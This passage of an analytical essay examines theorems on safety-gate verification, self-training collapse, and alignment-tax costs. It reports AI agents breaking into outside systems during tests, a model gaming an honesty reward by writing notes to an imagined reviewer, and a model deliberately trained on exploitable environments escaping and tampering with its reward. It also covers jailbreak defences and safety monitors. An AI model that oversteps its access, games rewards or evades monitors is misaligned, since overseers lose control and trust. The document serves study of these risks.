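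These versions show that the result does not depend on unlimited computing time or perfect accuracy, but they still concern programs designed around the system's own answers. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is a worst case, and that a system subject to it "could still solve a vast number of interesting instances". They also speculate that programs that call the system judging them may become plausible as AI systems grow more general. That seems right, since software often calls language models already. But the result also requires the program to do the opposite of the verdict it receives, and there is little reason to write such a program except to defeat the checker.

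In the abstract of the 2025 version, Panigrahy and Sharan caution that real deployments may rely on "alternate, practical interpretations" of safety and trust, which are very different from their formal definitions. They define a safe system as one that never says anything false, so a system that gives a terrorist correct instructions for making a nerve agent counts as safe, while one that miscounts the letters in a word even once does not. Trusting a system, as the theorem defines it, means assuming that it makes no errors at all, whereas passengers trust an airline although they know that aircraft occasionally crash. A system that surpassed every scientist alive would still not be an AGI by their definition if it had to answer "don't know" about $G$.

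Someone who reads the title with the everyday meanings will think it means that people cannot have a powerful AI system that is both harmless and trustworthy. Under the paper's definitions, the theorem is that if people assume a system never makes a false claim, and they are right, then there is some question they can answer and the system cannot. For the 2026 version, Panigrahy and Sharan replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". The core argument stayed the same, but the new title is much harder to mistake for a claim about whether AI will harm anyone.

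## Trade-offs that hold in the limit

Turing's, Rice's and Löb's theorems each rule something out completely. An asymptotic trade-off describes only the limiting shape of the curve relating safety to capability, but a laboratory works at one point on that curve and needs the actual values there.

### What a limit leaves open

Suppose one method of checking a system with $n$ parts takes $2^n$ steps and another takes $n^{10}$. In the limit the exponential method is far slower, because $2^n$ eventually overtakes any fixed power of $n$. But it is faster for every system with between 2 and 58 parts. With 30 parts it takes about a billion steps, while the polynomial method takes about 590 trillion. Constants can matter as much as exponents. If one method takes $n$ hour-long steps and another takes $n^2$ microsecond steps, the second is faster until $n$ reaches 3.6 billion.

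Worst-case complexity results are asymptotic claims too. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in that class. One example is deciding whether a machine with $n$ on-off switches and a list of rules for changing them can ever reach a certain harmful setting. Most computer scientists believe that, on the worst machines, the time any method needs to decide this grows faster than every fixed power of $n$. If they are right, every method will be slow on some large machines, but we can't infer from this which machines those are, how large they have to be, or how long a check takes when $n$ is 50. Gumbau Mezquita's warning about impractical searches in finite systems is a worst-case claim of this kind, and solvers often succeed on large examples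 of problems that are hard in the worst case.

### Finite risk on an endless run

The most detailed asymptotic argument about self-improvement is in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint that Arsenios Scrivens released in March 2026. It requires the probabilities $\delta_n$ of accepting an unsafe update to have a finite sum, and the probabilities $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ of accepting a safe one to have an infinite sum. Its main theorem is that no gate that classifies updates can meet both conditions if $\delta_n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p > 1$.

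A classifier, in this argument, reduces an update's parameters to a few features, such as test scores, and accepts the update if the features fall in some region $A$. Let $P^+$ and $P^-$ be the distributions of the features among safe and unsafe updates. The likelihood ratio $\ell(x)$ measures how many times more common the features $x$ are among safe updates than among unsafe ones. The two acceptance rates are then

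$$\delta = \int_A dP^-, \qquad \mathrm{TPR} = \int_A \ell \, dP^-.$$

To make $\delta$ small, the gate has to shrink $A$. It can keep the features with the highest likelihood ratios, but if very high ratios are rare, it will lose most of the safe updates as well. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, makes this precise. For any $\alpha > 1$,

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \left(\int \ell^{\alpha}\, dP^-\right)^{1/\alpha} \left(\int_A dP^-\right)^{1-1/\alpha} = C_\alpha\, \delta^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

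The constant $C_\alpha$ depends on how much the distributions differ, and not on the choice of $A$. If $\delta_n$ is at most $c/n^p$, then $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ is at most a constant times $1/n^{p\beta}$, so its sum over $n$ is finite whenever $p\beta > 1$. This condition holds for any $\alpha$ above $p/(p-1)$, so the theorem requires $C_\alpha$ to be finite for at least one $\alpha$ in that range.

Suppose the features follow two normal distributions with equal variance and means one standard deviation apart, and the gate keeps $\delta_n$ to $1/(100n^2)$. With $\alpha = 3$, the bound implies that the $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ sum to less than 0.46. We would therefore expect this gate to accept fewer than one proposal in an endless run, even if every proposal were safe.

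The theorem does not apply when risk falls slowly. The schedule $\delta_n = 1/(n \ln^2 n)$ has a finite sum, about 2.1 if it starts at $n = 2$, but the bounds on $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ then have an infinite sum. According to the preprint, the best classifier may meet both conditions in this case. For two normal distributions with equal variance, it always does, however close together they are. If their means are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ exceeds $\delta_n$ by a factor of roughly $e^{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln n}}$. This factor eventually outgrows $\ln^2 n$, so $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ eventually exceeds $1/n$ and its sum is infinite. The theorem therefore limits classifiers only on schedules where risk falls quickly, not in general.

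### The ceiling on a finite run

A more useful result in the preprint covers a run of $N$ steps with a risk budget $B$, the sum of the $\delta_n$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best gate for a given $\delta$ accepts the updates with the highest likelihood ratios. If the scores again follow two bell curves of equal width, $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, these are the updates that score above a cut-off.

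Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The cut-off that lets through a share $\delta$ of unsafe updates lies $-\Phi^{-1}(\delta)$ standard deviations above their centre. The centre of the safe updates is $\Delta$ higher, so the gate accepts a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + \Delta)$ of them. Each extra unit of risk at a step gains less than the one before, so the best plan is to spread the budget evenly, with $\delta = B/N$ throughout. The ceiling is

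$$U = N \times \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\right).$$

$U$ is the expected number of accepted updates if every proposal is safe. If only a fifth are safe, the gate accepts a fifth as many. The formula also counts every safe update as an improvement, whether or not it makes the system better.

The table gives the ceiling for a million steps and a risk budget of 1. The second column is the chance that the best classifier, given one safe and one unsafe update, would pick the safe one.

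| Separation $\Delta$ | Picks the safe one from a pair | Ceiling for 1,000,000 steps | Run length at which the gate must reject most safe updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 53% | 1.56 | 3 steps |
| 1 | 76% | 87 | 7 steps |
| 3 | 98.3% | about 39,800 | 741 steps |
| 5 | 99.98% | about 597,000 | about 3.5 million steps |

Every row follows from the same theorem, which determines the curve but not the separation $\Delta$, which can only be found by measurement. When $\Delta$ is 0.09, the gate does little better than one that ignores the features and accepts one proposal in a million at random. When $\Delta$ is 5, it accepts most safe updates for millions of steps.

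In the preprint's headline comparison, a classifier accepts 87 updates in a million steps, while a verifier, which accepts only updates it can prove safe, accepts about 500,000. This comparison assumes a separation of 1. At a separation of 5, the classifier would have accepted more updates than the verifier after a million steps, and the verifier would overtake it only after about 3.5 million.

The trade-off matters even in a short run. Suppose a laboratory puts 20 new models through a gate with a total risk budget of 0.1. If all 20 are safe, the best gate will accept about 1 of them at a separation of 1, and about 13 at a separation of 3.

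A laboratory can also increase the separation by combining tests. If $k$ tests have independent errors and each has a separation of $\Delta$, their combined separation is $\Delta\sqrt{k}$. Combining 25 such tests, each with a separation of 1, would raise the ceiling in the table from 87 to 597,000. An ensemble of classifiers is itself a classifier and so obeys the same bound, as Scrivens objects, but the bound is looser if the members use different evidence. Real tests often share blind spots, so the gain would be smaller in practice. A system that learns to satisfy the tests can also reduce the separation.

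### Measured separations

The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), measures $\Delta$ for small neural networks that control three simulated robots. It finds values of 0.091 for a two-jointed arm, 0.059 for a swimmer and 0.062 for a two-legged runner. With a risk budget of 1, these values give ceilings of 1.3 to 1.6 accepted updates in a million steps. If updates to large AI models are this hard to tell apart, classifiers will be almost useless as gates over a long run.

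These measurements may apply only partly to AI laboratories. The networks have between 496 and 1,824 parameters, and each update adds random noise to those parameters, whereas training changes parameters in directions that reduce a model's errors. "Safe" means only that the controller's reward is high enough, which for the arm is an average of at least −20.

The measured $\Delta$ also compares only the centres of the two distributions. Suppose safe and unsafe updates had the same centre, but the safe ones were twice as spread out. $\Delta$ would be 0, yet the best gate could accept about 14,500 safe updates in a million steps with a risk budget of 1. If the unsafe updates were twice as spread out instead, it could accept at most 2. In the experiment with the arm, one simple classifier had a total $\delta$ of 46 and a total $\mathrm{TPR}$ of 65. With a separation of 0.091, the formula limits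 total $\mathrm{TPR}$ to less than 56 on any run of up to 1,000 steps. The excess may be noise, or the measured separation may leave out information that the classifier used.

Scrivens also tested eighteen classifiers on a 240-parameter network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles, and reports that all failed the two conditions. Any gate with a constant error rate fails the first condition, however accurate it is, so this result is less informative than it sounds. In a separate test on artificial data with a separation of 2, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe updates and 18.5% of unsafe ones, but counted as a failure because its error rate never fell. A fair test of the conditions would use gates that become stricter on a planned schedule, but even then no finite experiment could show that a total is infinite.

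Stronger evidence comes from a deep network that received all 240 parameters. It classified its 1,000 training examples perfectly, but on new updates it had a total $\delta$ of 52 against a total $\mathrm{TPR}$ of 66. Since the parameters determine whether each update is safe, this result shows that the boundary between safe and unsafe updates was hard to learn from those examples.

### Where the overlap comes from

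The impossibility theorem assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe updates overlap, so that any region of features that safe updates sometimes occupy also contains unsafe ones. But Scrivens defines safety as a function of the full parameters, so two updates with identical parameters are either both safe or both unsafe, and there is no overlap for a gate that uses all the parameters. Overlap appears only when the gate compresses the parameters into features and loses information needed to distinguish safe updates from unsafe ones.

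Suppose an update has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, drawn independently from the same normal distribution, and is safe exactly when $a > b$. If a gate measures only $a$, the values for safe and unsafe updates overlap, with means about 1.4 standard deviations apart. A gate that measures $a - b$ also uses a single number, but it classifies every update correctly.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* argues that safe and unsafe updates must overlap because, if the safety boundary is smooth and updates can go in any direction, every neighbourhood of the feature space contains both. The feature $a - b$ is a counterexample, since every update for which it is close to 3 is safe. The preprint refers readers to its Appendix C for the full geometric argument, but the appendix does not contain it. The preprint also argues that if safe and unsafe updates were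 perfectly separable, a perfect rule would exist and nobody would need a gate. But a perfect rule can exist without anyone knowing it or being able to apply it easily.

Scrivens recommends replacing classifiers with a verifier based on distance. The verifier starts from a controller that has passed a full safety check and takes the smallest distance $m$ between the robot's path and an obstacle. It also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how far the path can shift per unit change in the parameters. An update that keeps the parameters less than $r = m/L$ from the original controller's cannot move the robot far enough to hit anything, so the verifier accepts it. In one experiment, $m$ was 0.326 and $L$ was 44.57, so $r$ was about 0.0073.

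This verifier also reduces the parameters to one number and accepts an update if that number falls in a certain region, so it fits the preprint's definition of a classifier. The theorem does not apply to it because no unsafe update has a distance below $r$, which violates the assumption of overlap. The real difference between classifiers and verifiers is the information they use. The distance gate uses a controller that someone has already checked, a measured margin, and a limit on how quickly behaviour can change, none of which is available to a classifier trained on labelled examples.

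Verification still has an advantage that the acceptance rates don't capture. In *Most Verification Is Just Bigger Classification*, harryfloyd writes that a verifier shows its work clearly enough for others to challenge it. A trained classifier might never accept an unsafe update, but nobody would have good grounds to be sure of that.

To keep its guarantee, the distance gate accepts only small updates. At their original scale, random updates to the 240-parameter network had a typical length of about 0.155, which is 21 times the radius $r$, so the gate would have accepted almost none of them. Scrivens made the updates about 30 times smaller, and the gate accepted all 500. A system could accept such updates forever, and so meet the condition on $\mathrm{TPR}_n$, without leaving the ball of radius $r$. When Scrivens searched for the best controller inside one such ball, performance rose by only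 3%, even though the search used 95% of the radius. To move beyond the ball, someone has to run the full safety check again on a new centre.

### The test on GPT-2

The preprint also reports a test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Scrivens froze the model and trained 147,456 additional parameters for 30 steps on text from Wikipedia. He measured safety by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The trained model had a perplexity of 16.3, and a changed version counted as safe if its perplexity stayed below 32.6. This tests whether the model still works, but a model with low perplexity could still give instructions for making a bomb.

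Scrivens estimated this model's Lipschitz constant from samples rather than deriving it from the weights. The method was to change the parameters in 100 random directions, measure how much the perplexity moved, and multiply the resulting estimate by a safety factor of 5, which gave 0.168. But a Lipschitz constant has to cover the worst direction. With 147,456 parameters, a small step in a random direction typically shows only about 1/384 of the steepest slope, and the steepest of 100 such directions would usually show less than a hundredth of it. A safety factor of 5 is far too small to make up for this. Scrivens states that the guarantee holds only if the estimate is a valid upper bound.

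With a margin of 16.31 and a constant of 0.168, the formula gives a radius of about 97. The experiment used a radius of 2.53, because Scrivens capped it at half the length of the original parameter vector. All 50 random changes inside this smaller ball were safe, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Of 100 changes outside it, 8 were unsafe. The preprint gives their distances only as more than 1.5 times the radius, or about 3.8. If any of the unsafe changes lay within the radius of 97, the formula would have certified an unsafe model, and the estimated constant would be wrong.

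Scrivens takes the small changes in perplexity inside the ball as a sign that the estimated limit is tight. The estimate allowed a change of about 0.43 at that radius, but the largest change in the sample was about 0.05. So the limit was loose in the directions tested, and the result provides almost no information about the worst direction.

A larger test in the companion paper, on a model with 7.6 billion parameters, also relies on an estimated constant. In that test, a set of 50 prompts revealed 20 safety violations that a simpler check had missed. A guarantee about a safety check applies to real safety only to the extent that the check reflects real safety.

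Scrivens concludes from the theorem and these tests that as self-modification spreads, "verification-based safety will be mathematically required". That follows only if the length of the run, the risk budget and the separation are also specified. The preprint lists cases the theorem doesn't cover, including runs of up to about 100 steps with a generous risk budget, and systems that restrict updates to a region already known to be safe. Nobody has established which of these conditions apply to large AI models.

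### Self-training without an outside signal

A second asymptotic result concerns models that learn from their own output. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, studies a series of models in which each one trains partly on text from the one before. Let $Q_t$ be the distribution of text that the model produces in round $t$, $P$ the distribution of real data, and $\alpha_t$ the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. The next model trains on the mixture

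$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1 - \alpha_t) Q_t.$$

Zenil's definition of outside signal covers human writing, feedback from an environment, results from a simulator, and outputs that an external verifier has checked.

If $\alpha_t$ is always 0, rare material disappears. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts that a model generates, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those texts. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 37%. If none does, a successor that only reproduces its training data will never output the fact, and neither will any later model. The model's averages also drift, because each round adds a random error and nothing corrects it.

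Zenil tracks this drift through the gap $e_t$ between the model's average and the true one. With a new error $\xi_t$ in each round, it follows

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha_t)\, e_t + \xi_t.$$

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of each new error. With no outside signal, the variance of the gap reaches $1{,}000\sigma^2$ after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing without limit. If 1% of the signal always comes from outside, the variance never exceeds about $50\sigma^2$. After only ten rounds, though, the variance is almost the same in both cases, at $10\sigma^2$ without the outside signal and $9.2\sigma^2$ with it. A laboratory that trains only a few generations this way therefore learns little from the limit about the quality of its next model.

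Zenil's collapse results require the outside share $\alpha_t$ to approach zero. If it stays above some positive level, an idealised model with unlimited capacity and no sampling error converges to the real data. Such a model can converge even if the share vanishes, provided it vanishes slowly enough. With $\alpha_t = 1/(t+1)$, for example, 99 rounds reduce the initial gap to 1% of its size, even though the outside share has also fallen to 1%. Convergence depends on whether the outside shares add up to infinity, as these do. However, the drift returns if every round adds a fixed amount of new error.

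The argument against the singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, also requires $\alpha_t$ to approach zero. Zenil argues that it must, because the usual accounts of the singularity describe systems that need less and less human or environmental input. But a system can stop relying on people and still learn from its environment. For example, a coding agent that runs its own programs and trains on the ones that pass their tests gets environmental feedback in every round, and this counts as outside signal under Zenil's definition. The theorem applies to such an agent only if that feedback also dwindles.

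Zenil states that the results do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse, and excludes systems with fixed external objectives or verifiers. However, one remark in the paper extends the impossibility to any field where no formal, executable environment contains the truth, because models will exploit imperfect verifiers. Models often do exploit them, but the proofs cover only signals that shrink to nothing, which is different from being imperfect.

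The best outcome the model allows is for $Q_t$ to match $P$, which means reproducing the existing data. A system that tries many solutions and keeps the ones that work can produce something better than its data, but the theorem does not cover that process.

Research on self-training suggests that Zenil's condition matters in practice. A survey by Chen and colleagues found that self-training works where a system can check its answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where it can't. They also report that almost every new system that revises its own output relies on an external signal, such as the result of running the code or consulting a solver. Keeping that signal reliable is an engineering task whose difficulty varies by field.

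Retellings of the result tend to omit its condition, which is that the supply of authentic data diminishes. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) describes self-training as "a fool's errand", and a blog post about Zenil's paper is titled "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!". An essay from Web Directions, which offers training for designers and engineers, criticises that post and similar ones for repeating the headline without the assumptions. Zenil's paper is partly responsible because it promises a proof of "the inevitability of model collapse", although it goes on to specify the condition. The full claim is that models trained more and more on their own unchecked output will eventually stop reflecting the data they started from. A laboratory can check whether this applies to its own training by measuring how much of the training signal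 comes from outside the model and whether that share is shrinking.

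## Alignment taxes: costs that depend on methods

A laboratory can raise the share of outside signal in its training, but the extra data or experiments cost money. Many safety costs are like this, and their size depends on the methods available.

### The best unsafe alternative

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea of an alignment tax and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with spreading the term. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines the tax relative to the cost of an unaligned system.

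The size of an alignment tax depends on which unaligned system the aligned one is compared with. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment there, reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The aligned model was more useful than the original, so the tax was negative in this comparison.

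But a rival could also train a model to follow instructions and leave out the restrictions on what it will do. Compared with that model, InstructGPT is less useful whenever it refuses a legitimate request, and Leike notes that the preference figure does not account for such restrictions. A fair measurement therefore compares the safe system with the best unsafe alternative, which usually performs better than the raw model the developer started from.

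In LessWrong's *Alignment tax*, the best case is that developers give up nothing by aligning a system. The worst is that they must either deploy an unaligned system or get no benefit from AI at all. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax can also be negative. That can happen if safety research produces a technique that improves the product and that nobody else had looked for. The advantage lasts until less careful developers copy the technique, because the best unsafe alternative then includes it too.

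### Lost capability, extra compute and delay

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes AI systems' competitiveness in performance, cost and date. Leike divides the alignment tax in much the same way, into lost performance, development costs and delayed release.

Developers can sometimes make up for an aligned model's lost performance with extra computing, and Leike suggests measuring the loss by how much extra it takes. If the model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match an unaligned one, it uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on 10% of its tasks and one on the rest, the extra computing is 30%. Leike puts this tax at 40%, but that includes the first attempt, which the model would have made anyway. The conversion fails when more attempts don't help, as when a model refuses every question about viruses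 no matter how many times it tries.

InstructGPT involved all of these costs. It did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation, though OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing GPT-3's original training data into the new training. Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that expense did not depend on the size of the model, so the same work on a model ten times larger would have been a much smaller share of the total. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. Leike warns against assuming this trend will continue, because people will need new methods once models do work too difficult for humans to judge.

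### How one safeguard became cheaper

Anthropic has published costs for successive versions of the same safeguard. Its constitutional classifiers are automated systems that monitor conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%.

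Anthropic puts the computing overhead of the latest version at about 1% and its refusal rate on harmless queries at 0.05%, which it calls an 87% drop. The drop in refusals is not a like-for-like comparison, because the 0.38% came from an earlier study with a different setup. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built their own copy of the older design and compared it with three newer ones:

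| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| A cheap classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| An internal probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

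On these figures, refusals fell by about a third, not by 87%, and both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one. Computing fell much more. Screening everything with a small classifier first, together with newer models and more efficient software, reduced it from 100 to 27.8. Using a probe for the screening then cut it by a further factor of about eight. The probe is a simple formula applied to the internal activity that the model already produces as it writes. In a worked example by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token, or fragment of text, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Many false alarms are acceptable because an alarm leads to a closer look, not straight to a refusal. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and checking the rest takes almost no computing.

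The evidence that the cheapest design is also the safest is weaker, because it rests on a comparison of 1 vulnerability with 13. If the oldest and newest designs were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the newest would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The designs also guarded different models. Still, the cost fell to about a thirtieth with no sign that protection had weakened. The theorems about gates hold equally for every version, so nobody could have used them to predict this change.

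### A more capable model can raise the tax

The trend reversed when Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Its classifiers had to guard against cyberattacks as well as weapons. To miss fewer harmful requests, Anthropic had them block many that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this safety margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before.

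Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get the model to identify software flaws despite the safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users from June 12 until July 1, although its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A developer with weaker safeguards saves money on them but runs a greater risk of losing weeks of sales to a similar suspension, so a fair estimate of the tax has to subtract that expected loss.

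Anthropic could choose between two alignment taxes for Fable 5, a later release or a model less useful for biology. It chose the second, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and redirected to a less capable model. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By August, an improved classifier had cut the number of redirected biology requests by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

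An average refusal rate doesn't show whether refusals fall mostly on a few users. Suppose one user in 2,000 is a virologist, everyone asks the same number of questions, and the classifier blocks every question from virologists and no others. The refusal rate is then 0.05%, the same as in Anthropic's report on the newer classifiers, but the model is useless to virologists.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

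Delay is harder to price than computing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of their hacking ability. In response, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then decided workload by workload what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold longer, until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and had by then delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its next model.

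OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only ongoing overhead it quantified is monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. If half of a project's computing goes on monitored work, monitoring adds 10% to the project's total. This is far above the 1% for Anthropic's classifiers, but the two systems do different jobs. OpenAI's monitor also starts with detectors that need little computing and read the model's internal activity, but it then passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. These examine the agent's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions, looking for anything from data theft to attempts to disable the safeguards.

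Anthropic had incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes major disruptions to its work before those incidents. In February the company discarded three days of training on one model, Mythos Preview, after the model began writing notes to an imagined reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April it froze for about a month all changes to its production training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. During a wider security effort that began the same month, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features.

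Only part of the month's delay was an alignment tax. Some of it was ordinary quality control that the best unsafe alternative would also have needed. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for faults, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. A developer with no interest in safety would also want to repair broken tasks, and a model that learns to cheat is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Such a developer would also benefit from stronger security, which protects its models from theft.

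OpenAI's two-week pause may have delayed its progress by less than two weeks, because it continued smaller training runs and evaluations while its largest run was paused. The delay may also have been longer than two weeks if the engineers who moved workloads to safer systems would otherwise have been improving the models. Neither company has published an estimate of how capable its models would have been without the interruptions.

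One experiment gives some evidence of what Anthropic's work on training environments prevents. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments it knew were exploitable. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment shows that exploitable environments can do serious damage when concentrated, but it does not measure how much damage the smaller number in a normal training run would have done.

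### How a small tax compounds

An alignment tax that applies once has a very different effect from one that recurs with every generation of systems. Suppose safety checks make each improvement cycle 10% longer. Twenty cycles then take as long as 22 would without them. If each cycle makes a system 10% better, the safer developer's system is at 83% of the level of a rival's that skips the checks when the rival finishes its 22nd cycle.

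The tax can also reduce the gain from each cycle. Suppose two developers start level and complete cycles at the same speed, but the safer one gains 9% per cycle and its rival gains 10%. After 50 cycles the rival has multiplied its starting level by 117 and the safer developer by 74, so their ratio is

$$\left(\frac{1.09}{1.10}\right)^{50} \approx 0.63.$$

The safer developer is at 63% of its rival's level, and the figure keeps falling towards zero. This apparent asymptotic trade-off follows from assuming that the tax stays at one percentage point forever, not from a theorem about safety, and a better method would change that assumption.

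The gap also looks smaller when we measure it in time. The safer developer needs a little over 55 cycles to reach the level its rival reached in 50. It always takes about 10.6% longer than its rival, a delay that may matter a great deal in a race between developers but very little to a hospital that uses the system.

A one-off delay does not compound in this way. If cycles take ten weeks and a developer pauses once for two weeks, it then stays at 98% of its rival's level. A tax that shrinks fast enough also does limited harm. If the shortfall starts at one percentage point and falls by a tenth with each cycle, the safer developer never drops below 91% of its rival's level. The rival, being less careful, may also have setbacks. If it loses five of its 50 cycles to accidents and their consequences, it ends at 73 times its starting level, slightly behind the safer developer's 74.

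Whether safety costs recur depends partly on whether protections survive an update. Gong and colleagues call it safety-property erosion when successive updates weaken a constraint that used to hold, even as performance improves. For instance, further training may make a model more capable but less reliable at refusing dangerous requests. The developer then has to restore the same protection in each generation. Leike adds that if AI systems do the alignment work, a growing performance tax on each generation makes the work on the next one more expensive.

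### Whether AI can do the extra work

Automation can increase the alignment tax before shrinking it. Suppose each cycle takes 90 days of development and 10 days of safety checks, which is a tax of 11%. If AI speeds up development tenfold but people still do the checks at the old speed, a cycle takes 9 days of development and the same 10 days of checks, which raises the tax to 111%.

Anthropic had a mild version of this problem in the spring of 2026. It was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge every environment that the automated reviewers flagged. Faults began to appear faster than the company could fix them. Adding people was not a complete solution, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

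If AI speeds up the checks as much as the development, the tax in this example returns to 11%. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Leike argues that developers could tolerate a very inefficient AI system for alignment research, because it would not have to compete for customers. Suppose the alignment work for a new model would take computing worth 1% of the model's development cost. If an aligned research system needed eleven times as much computing as an unaligned one, a tax of 1,000%, the work would still cost only 11% of the development cost. Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold penalty could be acceptable if researchers had to find a lasting solution only once. Delay would matter more, because alignment research that fell behind would force a choice between slowing the whole field and going on without it.

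Conitzer doubts that people can hand alignment research over to AI completely. If they build a system to do all further alignment research and then step back, building it is their last piece of alignment work, and everything afterwards depends on whether they got it right. Conitzer doubts that they would, because people understand so poorly the situations the system would have to handle. This objection does not apply to a monitor or research assistant whose results people can check. It does apply to the forecast that the tax will become negligible once AI does all the research, because that forecast rests on the assumption that people can trust the system.

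### From "not impossible" to "affordable"

The lack of a theorem forbidding safe self-improvement is no better guide to its cost than such a theorem would be. People who infer from this lack that safe self-improvement will be affordable, or that the remaining problems are routine engineering, make the same conflation in reverse.

Factoring large numbers is a good comparison. Nobody has proved that there is no fast way to split a number into its prime factors, but splitting a 600-digit product of two large primes is far beyond every known method on existing computers. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on this difficulty. A new algorithm could make the task easy, but until someone finds one, the lack of a proof doesn't reduce the computation needed.

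The cost for full recursive self-improvement is unknown, because no one can estimate the cost of a method that hasn't been found, and OpenAI admits that it does not yet have one for this case. Monitoring is easier to budget for, since a developer has a working monitor and can measure the resources it uses. Conitzer describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which starting full recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems, and one was to make sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to the participants having different scenarios in mind. A cost estimate that covered only fixing the vulnerabilities would leave out most of the list.

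Anthropic's classifiers became about thirty times cheaper to run, but that is no evidence that it will cost little to check whether a successor shares its designers' goals. The classifiers do one narrow job, in a system that people built and can test repeatedly. There may be no reliable way to check a successor's goals at present. If so, the tax is nearer the worst case in LessWrong's range, even though no theorem shows that it must be. Formal theory has not supplied an estimate either. Scrivens claims to formalise the alignment tax, but his bound applies only once someone has measured how well tests separate safe updates from unsafe ones. Designs that lend themselves to proof avoid some of these uncertainties but have other engineering costs.

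### When a rival faces the same choice

Developers may reject an alignment method even when its tax is manageable. Leike points out that customers can easily switch between language models, so a model that costs 10% more than its rivals could lose many customers. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which became more widely used, though Leike cautions that the products differed in other ways.

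Conitzer analyses the larger decision of whether to start recursive self-improvement at all. In the simplest version there are two players. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player who starts and an expected damage of $r$ to both players. One player's payoffs are:

| | Rival starts | Rival does not start |
|---|---|---|
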